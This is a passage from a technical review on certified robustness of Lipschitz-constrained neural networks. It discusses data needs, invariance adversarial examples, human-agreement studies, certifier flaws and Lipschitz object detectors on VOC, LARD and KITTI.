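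A later version by Wu and others drops most of the assumptions about the data, but its requirement is very weak for images. The Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), which is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1 for a single training image.

The law also describes how well a network can fit its training set, whereas the accuracy figures above come from new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic" open problem. More and colleagues make some progress for a network with one output and squared loss. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, e the training error on unaltered inputs and ρ the radius of the attack. They prove that the worst-case loss within that radius is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

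σ² − (√e + L·ρ)².

With σ² = 0.04, e = 0.01 and L·ρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. If the labels have no noise, the expression can't be positive, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap. The theorem therefore helps explain why fitting noisy labels too closely is dangerous, but not why certified networks do badly on images with clear labels.

### How much data robustness needs

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert argue that the main problem is a shortage of data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using a loss that demanded large margins. One network had nearly perfect CRA on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but its CRA on new images was far lower at every radius. So the network was large enough to be robust on its training data, although fitting the full variety of possible photographs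 might still take a larger one.

They then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of CRA at 36/255. Extra computation with the same data helped much less. CRA rises more slowly near zero and near 100 per cent, so each doubling can't keep adding 5 points indefinitely. Even if it did so up to 90 per cent, raising their certified network's CRA from 61.7 to 90 per cent would take nearly six doublings, or about 2.5 million images.

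The LipNeXt results fit this explanation. Adding generated images to the training of the 256-million-parameter network raised its accuracy by 3.2 points and its CRA by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. The gain was greatest at the largest radius, where CRA was lowest. Brau and colleagues doubt that more data can keep producing such gains indefinitely. They cite a scaling study of adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and gives no certificates. The best network in the study reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million generated images. The study predicts that robust accuracy has a ceiling of about 90 per cent, and that approaching it would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

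Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, and their proof depends on a small feature. Suppose each input has 16 large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one small feature equal to δ or −δ. The large features determine the label through an arbitrary table with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries. The sign of the small feature also gives the label, so an ordinary classifier can use it and never make a mistake. A classifier that must be robust at radius δ can't rely on the small feature, because a change of length δ sets it to zero. It has to learn the table instead, which doubles in size with each additional large feature. A thousand training examples cover at most 1.5 per cent of the 65,536 entries, and the classifier can only guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51 per cent.

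A perfect robust classifier exists in this example, since anyone who knew the table could use it. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy only because the answer is very hard to learn without the small feature.

### Weak signals in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested whether real photographs contain such shortcuts. They computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left about 2 per cent of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the rest reached about 85 per cent accuracy. Trained on only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02 per cent of the variance, it reached about 39 per cent, nearly four times the chance level.

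The last 1,024 components are almost useless for certification. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image's projection onto these components is typically about 0.2 long. Two such projections are typically about 0.28 apart, the smallest distance at which both can have a certified radius of 36/255. Prach and Lampert found that a robust network couldn't learn from these components even on the training images.

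They also built a dataset from only the first 16 components and those after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86 per cent accuracy on it, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35 per cent CRA. The components after the 512th have a typical length of about 2, far more than the radius of 0.14, so their size does not fully account for this result. Either the part of them that distinguishes the classes is much smaller, or the network failed to find a robust way to use it.

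These are the most direct measurements of what certified networks lose on a standard dataset, but they concern signals that are weak in ℓ2 rather than confined to a small area. A principal component usually spreads over the whole image. The experiment shows that CIFAR-10 contains useful weak patterns, but it does not show how many of them are local.

### Optimisation and the intrinsic trade-off

Certified networks are also harder to train, although better optimisation seems to have brought smaller gains than extra data. At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt has between 0.6 and 3.4 points more CRA than BRONet, depending on the radius. Removing either of the two techniques that stabilise LipNeXt's training lowers its results on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points. Prach and Lampert built an architecture that reached 93.2 per cent accuracy with one loss and 61.7 per cent CRA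 with another. The architecture could therefore generalise well and could fit training images robustly, but no loss made it both accurate and robust on new images.

Chiron and colleagues say that the habit of fixing L at 1 often limits expressivity and prevents the large margins that certificates require. Since changing L is equivalent to changing the temperature, this limitation is better understood as a problem with the loss function than as a limit on which classifiers a 1-Lipschitz network can represent.

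The remaining explanation is that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Prach and Lampert accept this for some data distributions but find it unpromising for image classification, because people classify images accurately and are not fooled by small perturbations. Their argument is convincing for CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. It is weaker where a small edit should change the answer, such as removing the nodule from an X-ray.

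On CIFAR-10, lack of data is the best-supported explanation, and its effect grows with the radius. On ImageNet, both accuracy and CRA still rise with model size, so capacity probably matters there too. The two explanations are compatible, because a larger model can make use of more data. Increasing LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters improved its CIFAR-10 results at every radius with generated images, but without them the larger of two models did worse at the wider radii.

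### Errors the benchmarks do not separate

These figures don't measure how many of the errors involve small features. Accuracy and CRA count every failure equally, whether the network missed a small detail, confused two similar dog breeds or failed on an unusual pose. Images with small, decisive details could account for most of the 16 points of accuracy that LipNeXt loses on ImageNet at the larger radius, or for almost none of them.

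Separating the two would take a different test. Researchers could group the images by object size and compare how much accuracy each group loses as the radius grows, or edit only the detail that determines the correct label and check whether the prediction changes as it should. Comparing certified networks with ordinary ones on the same images would show whether certification makes small features harder to use or whether those images are difficult for every network.

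### When the certificate itself is wrong

All the CRA figures depend on the certifier's bound on L being correct. Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, and the usual estimates for convolutions are not guaranteed to be upper bounds (*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, 2024). Small errors multiply across layers, so if a certifier underestimates the norm of each of 32 layers by 1 per cent, its bound on L is too small by a factor of about 1.37. A reported radius of 0.42 should be 0.31.

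*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) instead gives estimates that approach the norm from above. The method replaces a matrix W with WᵀW and repeats the step. After n steps, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then the 2ⁿ-th root of the result. For a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1, the norm is 3, and the estimates are 3.16 before any steps, 3.009 after one and 3.00006 after two. Stopping early overestimates the norm, which makes the certified radius smaller than it could be but still valid.

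Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used this method in a certifier whose code they proved correct with a program verifier. While building it, they found flaws in the published certifier for GloRo. To exploit one of them, they trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network's true sensitivity stays the same. But a bug in the rescaling step of power iteration made the certifier compute a tiny Lipschitz constant for the shrunken layer. As described earlier, the certifier then reported 98.42 per cent CRA, although Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A separate bug made the certifier accept any input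 whose class scores were all equal, at any radius.

These failures required someone to manipulate the weights or the input. On networks trained in the normal way, the verified and unverified certifiers nearly agreed, with CRA differing by at most 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. The verified bounds were also tight on MNIST, where the certifier certified 95.74 per cent of predictions at a radius of 0.3 and attacks failed on only another 1.72 per cent. However, Tobler and colleagues' certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, so it can't check the networks with the best published results. The network they trained on CIFAR-10 had just 57.7 per cent accuracy.

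Even a verified certifier's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding can make a network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the network as run on a computer has no Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for inputs where rounding invalidates a certificate. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found them only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At normal radii, Murray found no false certificates among the test images for three normally trained networks.

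An attacker who controls a network's weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large intermediate numbers increase the rounding error. The network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because a nearby image changed the prediction. The same attack on CIFAR-10 produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

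At lower precision, false certificates occur at radii closer to those used in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found them at radii of up to 0.009 without any manipulation. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which rounds eight times more coarsely than the standard 16-bit format. If the radii grew in proportion, they could reach about 0.07, half the smallest radius usually tested. This is a crude estimate from much smaller networks, and a network trained in low precision can still run in higher precision. Murray's certifier adds a separate allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz bound. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and reduced CRA only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in higher precision recovered most of the loss.

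## When the prediction is certified stable but the correct answer has changed

A certificate with no error in its proof or arithmetic can still cover an image that the network gets wrong, as with the X-ray whose certificate also covered the image without the nodule. Researchers call such an image an invariance adversarial example, because the network's prediction stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. The more familiar kind of adversarial example changes the prediction but not the correct answer.

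Tramèr and colleagues define both kinds precisely. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and O(x) the label that a person would give. Start from an image that the classifier gets right, and change it by at most ε to produce x*:

- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) is a valid label different from O(x).

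The word "valid" excludes images that people can't classify at all, such as a digit smudged until it is illegible.

The definition of a sensitivity example doesn't include O(x*), the correct label of the changed input. It assumes that no change of size ε or less alters the correct label. If that is true, there are no invariance examples within ε. But if such a change does alter the correct label, a classifier that correctly changes its answer is counted as fooled.

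### Images with identical scores

Invariance examples were originally defined with no limit on the size of the change to the input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, takes the class scores from part of the list and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to that of some standard networks of the time. They also used a gradient-based search to find similar failures in an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

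Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to predict the label but not to use every feature that bears on it. To fix this, they train a second classifier to recover the label from the numbers the first one ignores, and train the main network to prevent that recovery. Their networks had no Lipschitz constraint, so a network can be too invariant without one.

Without a limit on the size of the change, though, any ordinary mistake counts as an invariance example. If a classifier calls some 3 an 8, one can start from a real 8 and change it into that 3, and the prediction will still be 8. In a follow-up the next year, Jacobsen and colleagues therefore looked for invariance examples within the distances that robust models are meant to withstand. They argued that training for robustness can create such examples, and listed Lipschitz constraints among the ways to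 pursue that robustness.

One of its examples is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely alters the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust in ℓ∞. But someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes of brightness 0.45. A person would see the 4, while the rounding would erase the new strokes and leave the original 1.

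Another example has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Changing only the ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. For a typical point, this takes a change of length 0.70. Sensitivity attacks on the same inner points all fail, because ignoring coordinates can only reduce the measured distance, so a test that used only those attacks would not reveal the error.

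### Why no single radius avoids both errors

If the certified radius is greater than the distance at which the correct label changes, the network must make an error. A smaller radius can leave larger but harmless changes without a guarantee, which is less serious because a good network could still respond to them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. They are right about guarantees based on a fixed distance, but it doesn't follow that every robust network either misses a change in the correct label or responds wrongly to a harmless change.

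A better distance would avoid the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule mentioned earlier turns an aligned distance into a perfect classifier, using only one labelled example per class. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could create an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

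A useful distance can be much cruder, since it only has to be smaller for the harmless changes that occur in a particular application than for changes that alter the answer. The radius can also differ between images, because a Lipschitz certificate depends on the margin. A network can have a small radius at an image close to a label change and a large one elsewhere, but it doesn't score higher for this on tests that use one radius for every image.

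### The MNIST study

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models were robust to fairly large changes. They looked for the smallest edit that would make a person see a different digit, without using any of the models they later tested.

For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training images of other digits, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and chose the closest match. In the ℓ0 version, it kept only the pixels that differed by more than half the brightness range. It then grouped these pixels into clusters and dropped the clusters that weren't needed to form the new digit. The median edit changed 25 of the 784 pixels. In the ℓ∞ version, the program blended the original towards a digit of another class until the change reached a limit of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also edited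 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on the same new label. The table gives the success rate of the automated edits, and how often models agreed with people on digits whose label had changed:

| Automated edit | Success rate | Agreement, ordinary network | Agreement, five robust models |
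|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, median of 25 pixels | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The ordinary network also missed many of the changes, so robustness training made an existing weakness worse. Some edits exceeded the limits a particular model was designed for, and the ℓ∞ rows are based on only a few dozen digits.

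The handmade edits succeeded 26 per cent of the time at a limit of 0.3 and 88 per cent at 0.4. People are evidently much better than the program at finding small edits that change a digit, so the program's success rates underestimate the share of digits that have such an edit.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models for ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius, the less the models agreed with people on the edited digits. Even models trained for a radius below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network, although the edits were three or four times that size. The geometric argument doesn't predict this, because it implies errors only inside the radius. Training for robustness seems to have made the models less responsive to changes well beyond the radius they were trained for.

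### A certified model that people disagreed with

The most direct test used a model that Zhang and others published in 2019, which had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated edits at that radius, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade edits, its labels matched people's 12 per cent of the time.

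These two figures follow almost directly from the human results, because people switched labels on 37 per cent of the automated edits and 88 per cent of the handmade ones, while the model hardly ever switched. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed the wrong answer on the edited digits.

Zhang and others certified the model with bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer, rather than with a Lipschitz constant. The argument still applies to Lipschitz certificates because it depends only on the prediction staying the same throughout the certified ball.

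The percentages don't carry over in the same way, because they depend on the radius. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is very large for a digit. It allows white ink to darken to 0.6 and the black background to brighten to 0.4, which removes four fifths of the contrast. Certified Lipschitz networks usually have much smaller ℓ2 radii. Changing 25 pixels by more than half the brightness range has an ℓ2 length of 2.5 to 5, whereas the GloRo test described earlier used a radius of 1.58. An ℓ2 certificate with that radius wouldn't cover the typical ℓ0 edit in this study.

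### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to explain how a model can ignore what makes a 3 a 3 and still score well on the test set. Two features matter most in this task. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the correct label. The second is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the real world, matching it 50.5 per cent of the time. But people who build a dataset leave out untidy examples, which can create accidental patterns. In the task's curated dataset, the second feature matches the label 95.5 per cent of the time.

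A classifier trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99 has to rely on the second feature, because such changes can reverse the first feature but not the second. Its robust accuracy on the curated data is 95.5 per cent. But a change of more than 0.5 can reverse the first feature, and with it the correct label, without affecting the classifier's answer.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a real feature of this kind in MNIST. The number of bright pixels is probably a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but in this dataset it predicts 8s fairly well and remains predictive after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. The test set comes from the same curated source as the training set, so neither accuracy nor CRA reveals the problem.

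The required radius itself rules out the correct feature, so a higher temperature wouldn't help here, unlike in the earlier example with a broad feature and a small one.

### Data augmentation as a partial remedy

If developers know a property is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training so it no longer predicts the label. In the simplified task, randomising the second feature would leave only the first to learn from.

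Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits slightly before adding the adversarial changes. This made high robust accuracy at large radii harder to reach, as one would expect if accidental patterns had been helping the models. The models' labels also matched people's labels more often on the edited digits, but models trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

The remedy also requires knowing in advance which properties are irrelevant. In early 2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reported that no method had yet reduced invariance errors while preserving robustness to the usual attacks.

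### Robust models and people on natural photographs

Results from later studies of photographs are more mixed than those from MNIST. Most of these studies use adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates, and most test changes far larger than the training radius.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a photograph of a goose step by step into one of a terrier. At each step, they removed any part of the change that would have lowered the network's confidence in "goose". The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still confidently classified it as a goose. This worked on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained for robustness within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

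Relative to the terrier photograph, the final image is an ordinary sensitivity example, because a slight change to the photograph has changed the network's answer. The robust network did better by that measure. Its final images were typically at a Euclidean distance of about 11 from the target photograph, compared with about 3 for the ordinary network (for images of 224 by 224 pixels).

Balasubramanian and colleagues also mixed each original photograph with pairs of these final images and measured the network's confidence in the original class. Robust training raised ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83, which they interpret as greater invariance, but lowered DeiT-S's from 0.68 to 0.59. Many of the mixtures have no clear correct label, so high confidence in them isn't always an error.

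Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while a network's score for one class stays nearly the same. When they maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the images from a network trained for ℓ2 robustness more easily than those from an ordinary network. When they maximised the difference in deeper layers, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. So robust training made the network's invariances more like human ones at the pixel level, but this advantage shrank in deeper layers.

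In the newest study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers chose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched a person's choice about 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

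The average had to be near 50 per cent, because every human answer on these images agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. A classifier with human-like boundaries would have done much better than the others, but none of the four did. Seventeen other robust models, which weren't used to make the images, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose images that divide robust models, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. They also didn't limit how far an image could move from any starting photograph, so the study measures general agreement with people and doesn't test a certificate.

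### Label-changing distances at the radii now in use

Certificates force errors on photographs only if the certified radius is large enough to include changes that alter the correct label. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the usual radius for attacks on CIFAR-10, as imperceptible. They find that some attacked images partly resemble another class at 16/255, and that many attacks at 32/255 change the label a person would give.

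Four training methods lost between 5 and 16 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images when the training radius rose from 8/255 to 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this drop to contradictory training examples, such as a frog altered to look partly like a deer but still labeled "frog". A larger radius also makes learning harder when the labels are right, so the contradiction may explain only part of the drop.

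Even a perturbation limited to 8/255 can change the correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the scaling study of adversarial training mentioned earlier, examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled its best model. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified these images. Based on their classifications, 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39 per cent of these, or about 280 images, most of the human raters chose the same new label as the attacked model. The rest showed no clear object.

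That model's prediction did change on these images, so they aren't invariance examples for it. The benchmark counted the model as wrong on about 280 images where it agreed with people. A model certified at 8/255 that classified the originals correctly would have given those images their old labels and scored better. The sample of raters is small, and they found even the unaltered versions of these images difficult. But the attack was designed to fool the model, not to find the smallest edit that changes a human label, so there may be more such images. People can often see changes of this size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which participants correctly identified more than 80 per cent of altered images at 8/255, though people can notice a change without seeing a different object.

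*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used robust networks to design ℓ2 changes that would mislead people about larger photographs. A change of length 30 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels made about 90 per cent of people's answers differ from the original category. When the change targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Random noise of the same length doesn't affect people's answers, so the direction of the change matters as well as its length. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

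A theorem in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) suggests that such sensitivity is partly unavoidable. For any way of sorting all possible n-by-n images into classes, a change of ℓ2 length on the order of √n can move nearly every image in all but one class to another class. The theorem also covers human labelling, but nearly all possible images look like noise, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

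The table compares these edits, and the earlier goldfinch example, with the ℓ2 radii that researchers have used to certify Lipschitz networks:

| Dataset | Edit that can change the label people give | ℓ2 length | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 pixels redrawn | 2.5 to 5 | 0.3 to 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | every value changed by up to 8/255 | up to 1.74 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| ImageNet | goldfinch replaced with a pineapple | 19 | 0.14 to 1 |
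| ImageNet | change designed with a robust network | 30 | 0.14 to 1 |

In every row, the edits are longer than the certified radii. They are about 4 times as long on CIFAR-10, if the attack uses its full allowance, and about 20 or more times as long on ImageNet. Randomised smoothing certifies radii of up to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the length of the edits. Nobody has shown that these edits are the shortest possible, so the comparison can't prove that the usual radii are safe. But it suggests that Lipschitz certificates rarely force errors when the classes are whole objects that fill much of the picture.

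Small objects are the exception, as Tramèr and colleagues warned. How small depends on the radius. Suppose an object in a 224-by-224 photograph differs from its background by 0.1 in all three colour channels. Erasing it stays within a certified radius of 1 only if it occupies no more than 33 pixels, or about 6 by 6. At a radius of 36/255, the limit is less than one pixel. An ImageNet label seldom depends on so small a detail, and none of these studies of photographs made an edit that stayed within a certified radius. In object detection, however, an object that small can have its own label.

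## Small objects in detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Both tasks test small features more directly than whole-image classification, because the correct output includes every small object. A classifier can label a photograph "street" without responding to a distant pedestrian, but a detector must draw a box around that pedestrian, and a segmentation network must give the pedestrian's few pixels a different class from the road.

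The Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), a widely used design, predicts objects from six grids of features. For an image of 300 by 300 pixels, the finest grid has 38 by 38 cells, each about 8 pixels wide. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2017) explain in *DSOD* that this grid handles the small objects. At every cell, a classification head scores each class and "background", and a box-regression head adjusts the position and size of several preset boxes. The detector then discards low-confidence boxes and removes duplicates. Because each cell has its own scores, the detector can find a small object even if it barely changes the average over the whole image.

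Detectors are usually scored by mAP@50. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For each class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence. Each true object contributes the fraction of boxes that are correct, from the top of the ranking down to the box that matches the object, or zero if the detector misses it. The average precision is the mean of these contributions. For example, if there are three cars and the only three boxes are right, wrong and right, in that order, the cars contribute 1, 2/3 and 0, so the average precision is 0.56. mAP@50 is the mean of the average precision over all classes, given here in per cent.

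A detector can respond clearly to small objects and still have a low mAP@50 on them. Shifting a square box 2 pixels across and 2 pixels down lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.92 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.47 if it is 10 pixels wide, which is below the 0.5 threshold and counts as a miss.

### Building a Lipschitz-constrained detector

The earliest such detector was for autonomous ships. In *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2020) added spectral normalisation and GroupSort to RetinaNet, another standard detector. The modified network did better than the original under moderate noise, but it had only two classes to tell apart, and the tests used noise and blur rather than adversarial attacks.

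LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, is a much fuller test. They rebuilt SSD's backbone, extra layers and classification head from orthogonalised convolutions, GroupSort and ℓ2 pooling, but kept one max-pooling layer. That layer's windows overlap, so each input value can appear in nine of them, which gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 3. The Lipschitz bound on the class scores is therefore greater than 1.

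Lébé and colleagues left the box-regression head unconstrained because it is an open question how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. Unlike class scores, box coordinates can't be rescaled without changing the prediction, and Brau and colleagues note that the universal approximation results for Lipschitz functions cover only networks with a single output. An unconstrained box head can amplify weak features to place a box accurately, but the detector still misses the object if the classification head scores it as background.

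In the blog post *1-Lipschitz Layers Beyond Classification*, Tran trained a very small SSD to detect house numbers. The version built entirely from spectral-norm layers scored 0.00 mAP, while the ordinary network scored 78.79. This suggests that constraining every layer can severely harm detection, but it is weak evidence about what such a detector could learn, because a poor training set-up could also produce a score of exactly zero.

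LipSSD's box head has no Lipschitz constraint, so the network as a whole has no known Lipschitz constant, and its robustness results come from adversarial attacks rather than certificates.

### Everyday photographs

On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, the constraint greatly improved robustness but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Lébé and colleagues report these mAP@50 scores, with attacks of length up to 3 (about 1.5 brightness steps per value if spread evenly):

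| Test | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Attack that makes objects vanish | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| Attack that creates false objects | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| Attack that changes classes | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| Attack on the classification loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Attack on the localisation loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |

As in classification, a correct response can lower the score on attacked images. An attack of length 3 can erase a faint object about 17 pixels wide, but the evaluation still uses the original boxes, so a detector that reports nothing there loses points. Scores on unaltered images don't have this problem, so they are the better guide to whether the constraint makes a detector miss objects.

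SLipSSD is a variant of LipSSD that multiplies the output of each convolution by √(fan-out/fan-in), roughly the square root of the ratio of output channels to input channels. From the image's three colour channels to the finest grid's 512 channels, these factors multiply to about √(512/3), or 13. The outputs of GroupSort and the pooling layers scale in proportion to their inputs, so SLipSSD can compute much the same class scores as LipSSD, only larger. It is therefore close to a LipSSD with a looser bound or, equivalently, one trained at a higher temperature. The rescaling alone accounts for 8.5 points on unaltered images.

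Lébé and colleagues also retrained SLipSSD at several temperatures. Lower temperatures reduced mAP@50 on unaltered images and raised it under the vanishing attack. The same trade-off appeared when the attack targeted the localisation loss, although the temperature enters only the classification loss. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes the features the backbone learns. Some of the drop in accuracy on VOC therefore depends on the training temperature and isn't inherent to the constrained layers. Even so, none of their constrained detectors matched the standard SSD on unaltered VOC photographs.

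The lack of pretraining probably explains another part of the gap. Detectors usually start from a backbone trained on ImageNet, but the orthogonality constraint ruled this out for LipSSD. *Object Detection from Scratch with Deep Supervision* (2018) reports that an ordinary SSD scores 77.2 on VOC with pretraining and 69.6 without it. If the lack of pretraining lowered the constrained detectors' scores by the same 7.6 points, it would account for about a third of LipSSD's deficit of 22.1 points and over half of SLipSSD's 13.6. Nobody has measured the effect of pretraining on a Lipschitz-constrained detector, so the true figure could be larger or smaller.

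But a detector can perform well without pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained a redesigned network from scratch and reached 77.7 on VOC. Its dense connections carry the training signal more directly to the early layers. Weak gradients in early layers are a known problem for constrained networks, so similar connections might help them too.

Adversarial training without any Lipschitz constraint lowered the standard SSD's score on unaltered images by a similar amount, from 78.7 to 64.1, about one point below SLipSSD. Adding adversarial training to SLipSSD lowered its score by only another 3.9 points. Under a vanishing attack of length 5, the combination scored 34.7, compared with 33.1 for the adversarially trained SSD and 7.3 for SLipSSD alone. A loss of 14 points can therefore occur without Lipschitz layers, although the two methods may make the detector miss different objects.

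### Runways and road scenes

If Lipschitz constraints generally made detectors miss small objects, the damage should be obvious on LARD, a dataset of runways seen from landing aircraft. Most images contain one very small runway or a few. On KITTI, a set of road scenes, the detector has to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians of many sizes. With attacks of length up to 1, Lébé and colleagues measured these mAP@50 scores:

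| Dataset and test | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARD, unaltered | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| LARD, vanishing attack | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 |
| KITTI, unaltered | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| KITTI, vanishing attack | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |

The constraint cost LipSSD 0.3 points on LARD and 3.0 on KITTI, and SLipSSD slightly outscored the standard detector on both.

The runways are small. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated the images in *LARD 2.0* with a 60-degree field of view, at distances from 6,000 metres down to 280 metres. From 6,000 metres, a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long is about 7 pixels wide at its near end and 16 pixels tall. They drew ten positions from each of three distance ranges, two of which lie entirely beyond 2,500 metres, so such a runway would be no more than 16 pixels wide in about two thirds of the planned images. If LipSSD were generally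 unable to respond to small objects, its score would have fallen by far more than 0.3 points.

Bougacha and colleagues chose images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels so that runways would remain recognisable at 6,000 metres, and LipSSD received them at that size. At the 300 by 300 pixels used for VOC, the most distant runway would measure about 2 by 5 pixels. Shrinking the image also lowers the limit on a bounded network's response. At a contrast of 0.1, erasing this runway takes a change of length 1.6 in the large image but less than 0.5 in the small one. The results on LARD and VOC therefore don't conflict, but resolution may not be the main reason they differ, because the datasets also have different numbers of classes and training images.

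LARD is easy in other ways too. It has one class, clear weather and only runways with standard threshold markings, and an airport's taxiways and surroundings may help a detector locate the runway. A faint object without such context could be much harder for a constrained detector to find.

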